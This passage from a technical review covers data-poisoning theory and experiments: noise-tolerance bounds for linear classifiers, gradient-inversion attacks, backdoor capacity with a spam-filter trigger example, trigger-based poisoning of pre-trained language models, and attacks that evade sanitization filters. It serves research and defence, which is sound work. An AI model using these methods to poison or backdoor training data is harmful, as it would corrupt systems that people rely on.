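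This second guarantee needs stronger assumptions about the data. Each class must be a mixture of a few log-concave distributions, which have one peak and thin tails, as a normal distribution does. Each distribution must also be nearly isotropic, with about the same spread in every direction. Word counts in e-mail probably violate this condition, since a few words are common and most are rare.

Neither guarantee requires exact linear separability. If 1% of the clean examples fall inside the margin or on the wrong side, Talwar counts them as poison and applies the theorem to the rest. The classifier then tolerates about one percentage point less real poison, and the possible error rises by one percentage point.

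These theorems do not compare linear models with non-linear ones. Talwar could not extend the argument fully to kernel SVMs, which fit curved boundaries by running a linear SVM on a very large set of derived features. The proof needs roughly as many training examples as features, and a kernel SVM may have far more features than examples.

### Later work on malicious noise

Learning theorists model this problem as learning a halfspace (one side of a hyperplane) under malicious noise. Each training example is clean with probability 1 − η. Otherwise, an adversary who knows the learning algorithm may replace it with any point and any label. Because η is a share of the whole training set, it corresponds to a poisoning ratio of about η/(1 − η).

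*Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2024) compares how much noise a learner can tolerate under different assumptions. In the table, e is the error the learner must achieve on clean data, and the tolerances omit constant factors.

| Assumption about the clean data | Learner | Malicious noise tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Margin γ only | Any method that minimises a convex loss | At most about eγ |
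| Isotropic log-concave | Specialised algorithm | About e |
| Margin γ and log-concave mixture | Ordinary SVM (Talwar) | About γ |
| Margin γ and log-concave mixture | Reweighted hinge loss (Shen) | A constant |

A margin alone gives weak protection to a learner that minimises hinge loss. With γ = 0.1 and a required error of 1%, the noise limit is on the order of 0.1%. The guarantees become much stronger when the clean data also have a regular shape, because distant or tightly clustered poison then looks different from clean data.

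Shen's algorithm uses that difference. Before training, it gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, chosen so that the weighted data do not vary too much in any direction. Poisoned points that pull strongly in one direction get low weights. The algorithm then minimises the weighted hinge loss. The resulting linear classifier has a built-in defence, so the guarantee does not extend to an ordinary SVM.

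Shen proves the result only for noise rates up to 1/2³², or about one malicious example in 4.3 billion, and notes that a more careful proof would improve this constant only slightly. One version of the theorem replaces the margin with a minimum distance between the boundary and the centre of each cluster, which is close to the idea of class separation. For 784 inputs, a required error of 1% and a 5% chance of failure, the formula requires each centre to be at least 13,000 standard deviations from the boundary. For handwritten sixes and nines, the two class means are about seven standard deviations apart. The theorem shows that tolerance need not shrink with the margin or the required error, but its guarantee does not cover datasets like this one.

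*Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025) extends the result to problems in which only a few inputs matter. The number of training examples required grows with the number of relevant inputs but only with the logarithm of the total number of inputs, so adding irrelevant inputs increases it only slightly. The paper again assumes both a margin and a mixture of log-concave distributions.

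### Why exact separability alone guarantees nothing

In the malicious-noise model, the clean data are linearly separable by definition. But, as Shen recounts, Kearns and Li proved in 1988 that without further assumptions no algorithm, even with unlimited computing time, can guarantee an error of e unless the noise rate is at most e/(1 + e). With 3% malicious examples, the best possible guarantee is therefore an error of about 3.1%.

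Minimising hinge loss can fail even when the corruption is mild. *Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise* (2015) studies data in which a hyperplane sets the true labels and each label then flips with a limited probability. For any limit on that probability, the paper constructs a distribution on which the hinge-loss classifier stays worse than the best linear classifier by a fixed amount, no matter how many examples it is trained on. Earlier examples of such failures relied on errors far from the boundary.

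A few poisoned points can make a linear classifier fail completely on an exactly separable task. In one example, 5,000 blue points lie 1 mm to the right of the centre of a two-metre ruler and 5,000 red points lie 1 mm to the left, so a boundary at the centre classifies all of them correctly. The attacker adds six points labelled red at the far right end and six labelled blue at the far left end, a poisoning ratio ε of 0.12%. The clean points are m = 0.001 metres from the centre and the poisoned points are u = 1 metre from it, so εu is 0.0012 and exceeds m. A linear classifier trained with hinge loss and no regularization therefore reverses direction and misclassifies all 10,000 clean points.

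Measuring class separation would not have revealed this vulnerability either. All the points in each class coincide, so their spread is zero and Sep/SD is infinite. The classifier is vulnerable because the constraint set is 1,000 times as wide as the gap between the classes. If the two classes were 500 mm from the centre, the same attack would need more than 5,000 poisoned points to reverse the classifier.

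## Theory: what extra capacity gives an attacker

Extra parameters give the learner more ways to fit clean data and an attacker more ways to change the trained model. In theoretical studies, whether the learner or the attacker gains more depends on the attacker's goal and the amount of clean data. Most of the results compare small models with large ones of the same kind, so they don't show whether linear or non-linear models are more vulnerable.

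### A limit that applies to every model

The e/(1 + e) limit on malicious noise, where e is the required error, does not depend on a model's capacity, so it is the same for linear classifiers and neural networks. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* notes that it holds for every non-trivial class of models, however many training examples the learner has.

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, obtain such limits with the method of induced distributions, in which the adversary makes the training data look the same under two different true classifiers. Suppose two classifiers agree on input A but disagree on input B, and B makes up 3% of the clean data. An adversary who controls 2.91% of the training set fills that share with copies of B that have the wrong label. Among 10,000 training examples, about 291 copies of B then have the correct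 label and 291 have the wrong one. The data don't show which label is right, so extra capacity doesn't help the learner, and a wrong guess gives it an error of 3%.

This argument depends on the adversary choosing the labels. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) points out that when labels instead flip at random, at a rate below one half, many efficient algorithms can reach any desired accuracy.

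Capacity does affect how much data a learner needs when the noise is close to the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that the learner needs at least on the order of

e/Δ² + d/Δ

examples, where Δ is the gap between the noise rate and the limit. The number d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For a linear classifier, it is the number of inputs plus one. With a required error of 3% and 2% noise, the second term is about 1,100 for a VC dimension of 10 and 86,000 for a VC dimension of 785, leaving out constant factors. The bound depends on a model's VC dimension and not on the shape of its boundary.

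### One point against an undefended linear model

*The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) compares small and large linear models, using logistic regression and linear regression. Linear regression predicts a number w·x and minimises the squared error. Each model has D parameters, one for each input number, and is trained on H honest and P poisoned examples.

Both models learn from gradients. An example's gradient is a vector that describes how its loss changes as each weight changes, and training can end where the gradients of all the examples add up to zero. In linear regression, the gradient of half the squared error is

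(w·x − y)x

where y is the example's label. This vector always lies along x, so an attacker who chooses x also chooses the line along which the example pulls the weights.

Hoang claims in the gradient inversion lemma that for any weights w and any vector g, some example has the gradient g at w. For linear regression with loss ½(w·x − y)², the gradient is (w·x − y)x, so the attacker can produce g by setting x = g and y = w·g − 1. To impose a particular model, the attacker adds up the honest examples' gradients at the desired weights and inserts one example whose gradient cancels the sum.

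Suppose 1,000 honest examples have a single input with a variance of 1 and lie exactly on the line y = 2x. The attacker wants a slope of −5. At that slope, the honest gradients add up to about −7,000, so the attacker inserts a point at x = 7,000 with the label −35,001, whose gradient cancels them and gives the trained model a slope of −5. The same method works for any number of parameters, so even the smallest linear regression is fully vulnerable without a defence.

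A constraint set can block the attack. Hoang notes that an attacker limited to ordinary pixel values cannot produce every gradient. In the one-input example, the defender would have to limit the labels as well as x, because x = 3 with a label of about −2,348 has the same gradient.

The lemma is too strong as stated for logistic regression. The gradient is (p − y)x, where p is the predicted probability of class 1 and y is 0 or 1. Its dot product with the weights w is (p − y)(w·x), which the attacker cannot make less than about −0.28 with any choice of x and y. A single point can still turn the weights in any direction, and so determine every predicted label, if the attacker accepts small weights and therefore unconfident predictions.

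### Why robust averaging can fail in large linear models

Gradient descent trains a model by repeatedly moving the weights a small step against the average gradient. One huge gradient can dominate an ordinary average, so defenders replace it with a more robust one. Hoang's theorem covers two replacements:

- The clipped mean shortens every gradient longer than a set limit before averaging.
- The geometric median is the vector with the smallest total distance to all the gradients.

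When honest examples outnumber poisoned ones, neither lets an attacker set the average to any value, but Hoang shows that the attacker may still be able to choose the model.

The attack on the geometric median does not need large gradients. For linear regression, the attacker draws P inputs from the same distribution as the honest data and labels each one with the target model's prediction, so their gradients are all zero at the target weights. Moving the median a small distance t away from zero adds Pt to its total distance from the poisoned gradients. It reduces the total distance from the honest gradients by at most t times the length of the sum of their unit vectors. If that length is no more than P, the median stays at zero and training stops at the attacker's target.

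When a model has many parameters, the honest gradients largely cancel, so their sum is short. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, so a typical honest gradient has only about 1/√D of its length in any given direction, or 1% with 10,000 parameters. The attacker, however, can make the gradients of all the poisoned examples reinforce each other. Hoang proves that the expected value of an honest unit gradient has length at most 12/√D. With some allowance for chance, the attack works when P ≥ 13H/√D, or equivalently D ≥ 169H²/P².

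Theorem 1 has four conditions:

- The honest inputs are isotropic, meaning that they are equally likely to point in any direction.
- D is at least 1,024.
- H is at least 6,272·D·ln D.
- D is at least 169H²/P².

Under these conditions, for any target model, the probability is at least 1 − 2/D that the attacker can find P examples that make the target a stationary point of training. Gradient descent stays at a stationary point once it gets there, but the theorem does not show that training from an ordinary starting point would reach it. Hoang therefore somewhat overstates the result by calling it "arbitrary model manipulation".

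The third condition also makes the theorem hard to apply. With 100 honest examples for each poisoned one, the attack requires D ≥ 1.69 million, and the theorem then requires about 150 billion honest examples and 1.5 billion poisoned ones. In a remark, Hoang replaces the third condition with P ≥ 728√(H ln D), which halves both counts at the smallest permitted D.

| Poisoning ratio | Smallest D | Honest examples, Theorem 1 | Honest examples, with the remark |
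|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16,900 | 1.0 billion | 0.5 billion |
| 1% | 1.69 million | 152 billion | 76 billion |
| 0.1% | 169 million | 20 trillion | 10 trillion |

If poisoned examples are in the minority, even the version of the theorem in the remark applies only to training sets with at least about 3.7 million honest examples. Hoang concludes that linear models with millions of parameters trained on web data are "highly insecure". The theorem does not apply to most datasets, so for those, support for that conclusion has to come from the argument about near-orthogonal gradients or from experiments.

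Isotropic inputs also differ from data whose classes are well separated. If the inputs follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction, Sep/SD cannot exceed about 2.6, even with clean labels. For the handwritten sixes and nines, Sep/SD was 6.92. When the classes are far apart, the gradients from unpoisoned data share a direction, so they cancel less.

The near-orthogonality argument also assumes that the attacker controls the inputs. Hoang estimates that an attacker who can only flip labels is √D times less harmful, because the flipped examples largely cancel out, as in Talwar's guarantee.

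### Experiments on the size of linear models

Hoang's experiments show damage with far fewer examples than the theorem requires. The synthetic experiments used 5,000 honest training examples, with 5,000 available inputs for linear regression and 1,000 for logistic regression. Earlier inputs had more influence on the true labels than later ones. Hoang varied the model's size by restricting it to the first d inputs, and averaged the results over ten random seeds.

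Under attack, the error followed a U-shaped curve as d increased. It fell at first because the model gained useful inputs, then rose until the trained model was worse than one with all its weights set to zero. The best model was smaller when there was more poison. With the trimmed mean, a defence that discards the most extreme values of each gradient coordinate before averaging, only two poisons in 5,002 (0.04%) badly harmed linear regression. The coordinate-wise median withstood more but still failed with less than 1% poison in logistic regression with 1,000 inputs.

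Some of the rise in error has causes other than poisoning. Logistic regression overfitted as it grew even without an attack, and the coordinate-wise median left some error on clean data. Linear regression with the trimmed mean shows the effect of poisoning most clearly, because without poison its error vanished when the model used all the inputs.

On MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, Hoang computed d random non-linear features of each picture and trained a linear classifier on them. The curves were again U-shaped, with poisoning ratios of at most 1%. This classifier can draw a curved boundary in the original pixel space, and more features give it more capacity in that sense too. But Hoang trained only the last, linear layer and did not compare the classifier with a fully trained neural network.

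These experiments inject gradients instead of poisoned data, which is their main weakness. In the synthetic experiments, the simulated attacker uses the current weights at every step to push them away from the correct ones. A real poisoned example is fixed before training, and its gradient changes as the model changes. Hoang justifies the substitution with the gradient inversion lemma, but the lemma gives an example for only one set of weights at a time. On the image tasks, the random features also lie between 0 and 1, so some gradients could not come from a real image. The results are therefore closer to a worst case than to a measurement of data poisoning. The experiments also test different defences from the two in the theorem.

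Hoang extends the argument to neural networks only informally, estimating that an attacker can manipulate a classifier with K classes when D exceeds roughly K·H²/P², ignoring logarithmic factors. Hoang expects the real threshold to be higher because a neural network's gradients do not point equally in all directions and an attacker may not be able to find an example with a chosen gradient.

Defenders could also raise the threshold by grouping examples by source, such as a user account, and combining one gradient per source. Hoang conjectures that the threshold, with H and P now counting sources, is about 100 times higher if every honest source supplies 100 examples. Regularization may also help, because it can rule out target models with very large weights.

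### How much data the task needs

The Lethal Dose Conjecture links resistance to poisoning to the amount of clean data that a task requires. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, consider an attacker who wants the wrong prediction on one particular input. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which any plausible learner can usually classify that input correctly. The conjecture is that with N training examples, no defence can tolerate more than on the order of

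N/n

poisoned ones. The attacker may insert and remove examples, and each insertion or removal counts once. Beyond this number, the conjecture holds that the attacker can reduce the chance of a correct prediction to that of random guessing.

A learner that needs n clean examples has trouble when more than about one in n training examples is poisoned, because a typical sample of n then includes a poisoned one. With 50,000 training examples, the limit is on the order of 100 poisoned examples if the input requires 500 clean ones, and 10 if it requires 5,000.

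Wang and colleagues prove the relationship between how much clean data a learner needs and how much poison it can tolerate in three simplified settings. In the first, a perfect feature extractor has already sorted the inputs into k clusters, and the learner only has to match them to k classes. This takes on the order of k examples, and poisoning about 1/k of the training set defeats any defence. In the second, the learner has to memorise unrelated labels for m inputs, and poisoning about 1/m of the training set is enough. In the third, the k classes follow normal distributions with equal spread in every direction. Classifying an input that lies much closer to its own class centre than to any other requires less clean data and tolerates more poison.

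Hoang cites this work as proof that the lethal dose decreases as models become more expressive. That reading needs an extra assumption, because n describes the most data-efficient learner for the task and does not depend on the victim's model. A larger neural network can make the victim less robust than the best possible defence if the network needs more data to learn the task, but some flexible models need less data than simple ones.

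A defence called Deep Partition Aggregation gives more protection when models can learn from less data. It divides the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes a majority vote. Each inserted or removed example affects only one model, so if 250 models vote 180 to 70 for the correct class, the attacker needs about 55 such changes to alter the result. If a model can learn from half as much data, the defender can make twice as many parts, and the defence withstands about twice as much poison.

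Wang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and a dataset of German traffic signs. They kept the network architecture the same but changed how training varied the images, for instance by shifting or recolouring them. With the new method, the network reached similar accuracy on CIFAR-10 from half the data, and the vote could provably withstand roughly twice as much poison. For traffic signs, the network needed a quarter to a third of the data, and the vote could withstand more than three times as much poison. Robustness improved without any change in parameter count, so data efficiency and capacity are separate properties.

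Under the conjecture, therefore, whichever model learns the task from less data is harder to poison, whether it is linear or non-linear. Because the conjecture concerns single inputs, Suya and colleagues argue that it can overstate the danger of indiscriminate attacks, since the poison that changes one prediction may not affect another. Even if an attacker can change any one of 10,000 predictions with 100 poisoned points, the same 100 points may not change them all.

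### Room for a backdoor

A model can learn a backdoor only if it has enough capacity for an additional rule. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, measure this extra capacity and call it memorization capacity. They assume that some classifier in the model class labels all clean data correctly, that the learner picks any classifier with the fewest training errors, and that the trigger does not change an input's true label.

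The memorization capacity is the largest number k of separate sets of inputs that satisfy two conditions:

- The learner can give these sets any combination of labels.
- For every combination, some classifier in the class produces those labels and still agrees with the true classifier on clean data with probability 1.

This number cannot exceed the VC dimension and can be much smaller, because it counts only the capacity left over after the model has learned the real task.

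Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor exists if the memorization capacity, counting only sets that the attacker's triggers can produce, is at least 1. If it is 0, no backdoor can succeed under their definition. A capacity of k lets an attacker plant k backdoors at once.

A linear classifier can have a lot of spare capacity. Suppose a spam filter has three inputs, and the third is zero in every clean message, so the clean data don't constrain the third weight. An attacker adds spam to the training data with the third input set to 1 and labels it as legitimate. The filter can fit these examples with a large third weight, say 10. If positive scores mean legitimate, an attacker can then get a spam message with a score of −4 past the filter by setting its third input to 1, which raises the score to 6. Clean messages keep their scores.

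If the model has d inputs but the clean data occupy only s dimensions, the memorization capacity is at least d − s. With 784 inputs and data in 500 dimensions, there is room for at least 284 backdoors. This helps explain why Khan and Abusaqer's white square worked on logistic regression. Digits usually sit in the middle of MNIST images, so clean examples do little to determine the weights on the corner pixels. Manoj and Blum prove that even a random trigger works with high probability if there are enough unused dimensions and the clean data have a margin. In that case, the attacker doesn't need to know which dimensions the clean data occupy.

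Other linear classifiers have zero memorization capacity. This is the case if the clean data fill a convex region and the boundary must pass through the origin, because turning the boundary even slightly changes the predicted labels of some clean inputs.

Manoj and Blum also give a non-linear example, in which the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the true label changes s times along that interval. A learner that allows d changes has a memorization capacity of at least (d − s)/2, rounded down. With one true change and 11 permitted ones, it can memorise five extra sets. The clean data cover the whole interval, so the spare capacity comes from the flexible boundary and not from unused inputs. The memorised sets can be single points, so the example shows that a backdoor is possible more than it describes a practical attack.

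This theory treats linear and non-linear models the same way, and neither kind is always safer. A flexible model that closely fits local subgroups may have more room for a backdoor, but a linear model with many unused inputs does too.

The number of poisoned examples that guarantees success is on the order of

(VC dimension + log(1/δ)) / a

where a is the permitted failure rate on triggered inputs and δ is the chance that the attack as a whole fails. This number does not depend on how many clean examples there are. As the clean dataset grows, the required poisoning ratio can therefore shrink towards zero. The guarantee requires more poison for a class with a higher VC dimension, but it is only an upper limit on what the attacker needs, so it does not show that larger models are harder to backdoor.

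Restricting a model's capacity can expose the attack. Manoj and Blum consider clean data with a margin of γ, triggers no longer than γ, and a cap of 1/γ on the length of the weight vector. With enough clean and poisoned examples, no permitted classifier can fit the whole training set with the required margin, and the defender can take this failure as a warning. Without the cap, a classifier might fit everything, and the defender would not get this warning.

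### A solvable theory of pre-training poisoning

Large language models first learn from large amounts of text, in a stage called pre-training. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) studies how much worse a model becomes on clean data as the poisoned share ε of that text grows. This measure corresponds to an indiscriminate attack, although the paper's language-model experiments use poison with a trigger.

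Their measurements roughly follow a power law, damage ≈ C·ε^a, where a is generally not a whole number. This is unexpected under ordinary smooth training because the loss has zero slope at the best clean model, so a small shift in the parameters increases the loss only in proportion to the square of the shift. If the shift is proportional to ε, the damage is proportional to ε², and halving the poison cuts the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues prove that a non-integer exponent can occur only if something breaks this smoothness.

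The solvable model is a form of linear regression. Each clean example involves one randomly chosen input, and its strength exceeds t with probability t^(−q). This heavy tail makes very strong examples rare but not negligible, and a smaller q makes them more common. The learner caps each example's influence at τ. A higher cap preserves more of the information in rare, strong examples but also gives poisoned examples more influence, and the shift in poisoned labels grows with the cap. The learner chooses the cap that minimises the total damage.

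Size enters through the ratio of parameters to training examples. If this ratio stays fixed while the poisoned share becomes very small, the exponent is

q/(q + 2)

If clean data first become plentiful relative to the parameters, it is

2 − 2/q

In the first case, each parameter depends on only a few examples, so one poisoned example can dominate a parameter, but few parameters receive any poison. In the second case, every parameter has many clean examples, which dilute the poison. The table shows how much the damage falls in each case when the attacker has one-hundredth as much poison.

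| Tail q | Exponent, fixed ratio | Damage falls by | Exponent, ample data | Damage falls by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.43 | 7 times | 0.67 | 22 times |
| 2 | 0.50 | 10 times | 1.00 | 100 times |
| 4 | 0.67 | 22 times | 1.50 | 1,000 times |

For q above about 1.24, a model with few examples per parameter is therefore more sensitive to very small amounts of poison than a model with many. Below that value, it is less sensitive. Simulations of the linear model matched both exponents. The theory does not imply that a larger model is always more sensitive, because doubling both the parameters and the training data leaves their ratio unchanged.

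Halder and colleagues also trained five language models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on web text. The poisoned text contained a trigger followed by gibberish or by a French translation of an English document. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same design and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, where higher perplexity means worse prediction. They did not test whether the trigger worked.

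Both C and a increased with model size at the planned end of training, and these changes can have opposite effects. Suppose a small model has C = 1 and a = 1, and a large one has C = 2 and a = 1.2. With 1% poison, perplexity rises by 1% in the small model and 0.8% in the large one. With 10% poison, it rises by 10% and 12.6%. The large model is more fragile only above about 3% poison, so which model is safer depends on the amount of poison as well as on C and a.

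C and a also changed during training, and larger models trained on more text, so some of the apparent effect of size may come from longer training. The budget listed for the largest model, 39.9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), is twice what the stated formula gives. The link between these models and the linear theory rests on assumptions about training that Halder and colleagues leave for future work. In their account, finite training time acts like the cap τ, because the model has not yet learned the directions in which the loss changes slowly. They found the heavy tail that this account requires in a model with 168 million parameters, but they did not measure it across model sizes.

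## Experiments on linear classifiers across datasets

The same attack can ruin one linear classifier and barely affect another trained in the same way on different data. Suya and colleagues measured this variation on seven two-class datasets and checked whether it depends on class separation and the size of the constraint set, as their theorems predict.

### Four attacks on seven datasets

They attacked a linear SVM and logistic regression with a poisoning ratio of 3% and no defence. The four attacks look for harmful points in different ways:

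- The influence attack moves its poisoned points step by step in the direction that most increases the test loss.
- The KKT attack starts from a target model that has a high test error but a low training loss. It then solves for poisoned points that would make training end at that model.
- The min-max attack inserts the high-loss points from the calculation of the min-max bound.
- The model-targeted attack also starts from a target model and adds points that pull the trained model towards it.

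Suya and colleagues flipped labels to make target models with error rates from 5% to 70%, and kept whichever attack did the most damage. The attacker could see both the clean training data and the test data. The constraint set limited pixel values to between 0 and 1 for the digits, and each feature to its range in the real data for Dogfish and Enron.

The table gives the results for the SVM. Sep/Size is the distance between the class means divided by the projected constraint size. When this ratio is low, the attacker can place poison very far away compared with the gap between the classes. The last column does not come from Suya and colleagues.

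| Dataset | Clean error | Error increase (points) | Sep/SD | Sep/Size | Training set exactly separable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 | Yes |
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 | Yes |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 | Almost certainly not |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 | Probably |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 | No |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 | Probably |
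| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 | Probably |

The same share of poison did about 14 times as much damage to Filtered Enron as to MNIST 1–7. The choice of attack mattered much less than the dataset, since the four attacks mostly performed alike on any one dataset. Results for logistic regression were similar, with increases of 1.8 to 2.5 points on the three most robust datasets, 5.8 on MNIST 4–9, 6.8 on Dogfish and about 33 on both versions of Enron.

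The datasets rank differently if damage is measured by the ratio of final to initial error. Poisoning multiplied the error by 10 on MNIST 6–9 (from 0.3% to 3.0%), by 11 on Dogfish and by 12 on Enron, so MNIST 6–9 does not look robust by this measure. Adult still looks robust, because its error grew by only 15%.

### Which training sets are exactly separable

A low test error does not prove that a hyperplane separates the training data. For example, Koh and colleagues call MNIST 1–7 "easily linearly separable" because an SVM had 0.7% error on it, but an SVM that makes errors has not separated the data.

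Hajnal (2026), in *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset*, tested the property directly. The test asks a solver for weights w and a constant b that satisfy

y(w·x + b) ≥ 1

for every training example x with label y. If the solver finds them, they define a separating hyperplane. If it proves that no solution exists, the data are not separable. This second outcome is what simpler methods cannot provide, since a training procedure that has not yet found a separating hyperplane might still find one later.

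Of the 45 pairs of digits, 38 were linearly separable, including 1–7 and 6–9. The exceptions were 2–3, 2–8, 3–5, 3–8, 4–9, 5–8 and 7–9. Adding the test images changed none of these results, so a single hyperplane can separate all the 1s from all the 7s in MNIST. The SVM in the benchmark still had an error of 1.2% on that pair, because regularization favors smaller weights even when they cause some errors.

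The sizes of the other datasets give a good indication of whether they are separable. Dogfish has 1,800 training examples with 2,048 features each, and Enron has 4,137 with 5,116. Both have more features than examples, so they are probably exactly separable, provided the examples are in general position. This condition matters for e-mail, since two identical messages with different labels would make separation impossible. If Enron is separable, so is Filtered Enron, which is a subset of it. Adult is at the other extreme, with 15,682 training examples and only 57 features in the version that Rose and colleagues use, and a linear model gets about a fifth of the test cases wrong.

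If these judgements are right, the smallest and largest error increases in the benchmark both occur on exactly separable training sets. The increases for the two sets that are not separable, or almost certainly not, fall in between. Exact separability is therefore a poor guide to how much an indiscriminate attack can damage a linear classifier. A large number of features may even make a dataset both separable and vulnerable, because it lets a hyperplane fit the training labels and gives the attacker more features to set to extreme values.

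### Filtered Enron and Adult

Suya and colleagues chose Filtered Enron and Adult to test whether clean accuracy reveals vulnerability. Removing the 3% of Enron messages closest to the decision boundary cut the classifier's clean error from 2.9% to 0.2%, the lowest in the benchmark, but did not make it more robust, and the attack still added 33.1 points to its error.

Sep/SD stayed at 1.18 because the filter had little effect on the overall spread. If the scores w·x were normally distributed, a Sep/SD of 1.18 would mean an error of about 28%. An error of 0.2% is possible only if the scores have a very different shape, perhaps like the earlier example of points on a ruler, with most close to the boundary and a few far away.

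Adult shows the opposite pattern. The SVM misclassified 21.5% of clean cases, and poisoning raised this by only 3.2 points. That increase exceeds the poisoning ratio, so the attack is strictly effective by Suya and colleagues' definition, but they still group Adult with the robust datasets. The high initial error can't explain why the increase was so small, since the SVM still had 78.5% accuracy to lose before the attack.

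Adult also has the highest Sep/SD in the table, which is surprising for a task with so many errors. This is because Suya and colleagues calculated both metrics only from test points that the clean model classified correctly. Suppose scores are positive on the correct side and negative on the wrong side, and each class has 40 points with a score of 2, 40 with a score of 4 and 20 with a score of −3. With all the points, Sep/SD is 1.4. Without the misclassified points, the class means move apart and the spread shrinks, so Sep/SD rises to 6. Adult's value falls from 9.65 to 1.45 when the calculation includes all test points, while the values for the other six datasets change by less than one.

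The metrics exclude misclassified points because the error increase counts new mistakes, and a point that was already wrong can't become one. When all test points are included, the metrics instead track the final error, which is high on Adult, at 24.7%. Because of this exclusion, Adult shows that the points a model classifies correctly can be hard to flip even when the classes overlap heavily, not that well-separated classes resist poisoning.

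### How strong the correlation is

Suya and colleagues describe both metrics as highly correlated with the error increase. For Sep/SD, the correlation calculated from the table is −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Much of that comes from the two versions of Enron, which share nearly all their messages. Without them, the correlation is −0.65, which could easily arise by chance with only five data points.

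When all test points are used, including misclassified ones, the correlation between Sep/SD and the error increase weakens to −0.71, although the correlation with the final error is −0.96. Logistic regression provides another exception. Adult's Sep/SD of 4.62 was slightly lower than Dogfish's 5.03, but the damage to Adult was less than half as large.

The attacks on Dogfish used poison tailored to its 600 test images, so Suya and colleagues used both training and test errors for the figure in the table. On the test images alone, the error rose from 0.8% to 31.8%, while the training error reached only 6.5%. Two poisoned examples, about 0.1% of the training set, raised the test error to 9.5%. Attackers rarely know exactly which inputs a model will be tested on, so the true error on new images is probably lower than 31.8%. It could still be well above the 8.7% implied by the table, which would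 make Dogfish highly vulnerable despite its fairly high Sep/SD.

All these figures also come only from known attacks. Some attacks on Enron did less damage with more poison, which an optimal attack never does. For MNIST 1–7, the upper bound on the error after any attack was far above the error from the best attack, and for Dogfish the bound was 34.9%. A stronger attack could therefore move a dataset out of the robust group.

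### Changing the constraint set

Experiments that change one property at a time are better evidence of cause than a comparison of seven datasets. Suya and colleagues enlarged the constraint set for MNIST 1–7 by letting poisoned pixels range from 0 to c instead of 0 to 1. The clean images and the clean model did not change, so the model's error stayed at 1.2% and its Sep/SD at 6.25.

With c at 1, 2 and 3, the error increase was 2.2, 3.1 and 4.4 points. A second set of runs gave slightly different values and went further:

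| Largest permitted pixel value | Sep/Size | Error increase (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 7.8 |
| 7 | 0.03 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 15.6 |

No real attacker could do this, because pixel values in a normalised image can't exceed 1. But this controlled experiment is the paper's best evidence that the size of the constraint set affects vulnerability. The damage rose more than sixfold even though the training data remained exactly separable.

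Data sanitization removes suspicious points before training, which shrinks the constraint set. Suya and colleagues applied two such rules to the Enron dataset. The sphere rule removes points too far from the centre of their class, and the slab rule removes points too far from that centre along the line between the two class centres. These rules raised Sep/Size from 0.01 to 0.11 and left Sep/SD unchanged. The attack raised the error from 2.9% to 34.8% without the defence and from 3.2% to 28.8% with it, so the defence reduced the increase in error by only about a fifth.

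The same defence worked better on data with well-separated classes. On Dogfish, it roughly halved the error increase from poisoning, to 4.3 percentage points. Suya and colleagues tested MNIST 1–7 with 10% poison because 3% had so little effect, and found that the defence cut the increase from 7.7 points to 1.0. However, the defence also doubled the clean error, from 1.2% to 2.4%.

Koh and colleagues had already shown how an attacker can get past such filters on Enron. They considered five, based on distance to the class centres, training loss, nearest neighbours and similar signs of abnormality. Their attacks raised the SVM's error from 3% to 24% with 3% poison. One method relies on a theorem that, for SVMs and logistic regression, an attacker can achieve any attainable result with poison at just two locations, one per class, if the permitted points for each class form a convex set. Crowding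 the points together therefore doesn't weaken the attack, and a filter that looks for isolated points will not detect them because each has close neighbours.

### IMDB and irrelevant features

Steinhardt and colleagues found a similar difference between datasets in 2017. When the defender knew the true class centres, none of their attacks raised the SVM's error above 4% on MNIST 1–7 or Dogfish, even with 30% poison. On IMDB, a dataset of positive and negative reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%.

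They attribute the difference to the large number of irrelevant features in the reviews. The training set contains 25,000 reviews and 89,527 distinct words, and most words are of little use in predicting whether the writer liked the film. Each additional word gives the attacker another input to manipulate, but it need not move the class centres further apart. The centres were already close together, so removing distant points ruled out few useful attacks.

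On Dogfish, 30% poison raised the error from 1% to 22% once the defender had to estimate the centres from poisoned data.

Koh and colleagues later raised the error on IMDB to 29%, again with 3% poison and despite sanitization. Suya and colleagues calculated a Sep/SD of 2.57 for IMDB and a Sep/Size of 0.002, lower than for any dataset in the benchmark. They did not run their own attacks on it because the computation was too slow.

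### Changing the class separation

Class separation is harder to change on its own. Suya and colleagues replaced the images farthest from the clean boundary with copies of the 3% of correctly classified ones and sevens closest to it, in both the training and test data. After ten rounds of copying, about a third of the dataset lay near the boundary. Sep/SD had fallen from 6.25 to 4.55 and the error increase had risen from 2.4 to 8.1 points, while the clean error stayed between 1.0% and 1.4%.

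The change also lowered Sep/Size from 0.23 to 0.12, so this experiment alone cannot show which of the two metrics was responsible. Other results help. The table compares five SVM results at 3% poison with about the same Sep/Size, a comparison that Suya and colleagues do not make.

| Data | Sep/Size | Sep/SD | Error increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
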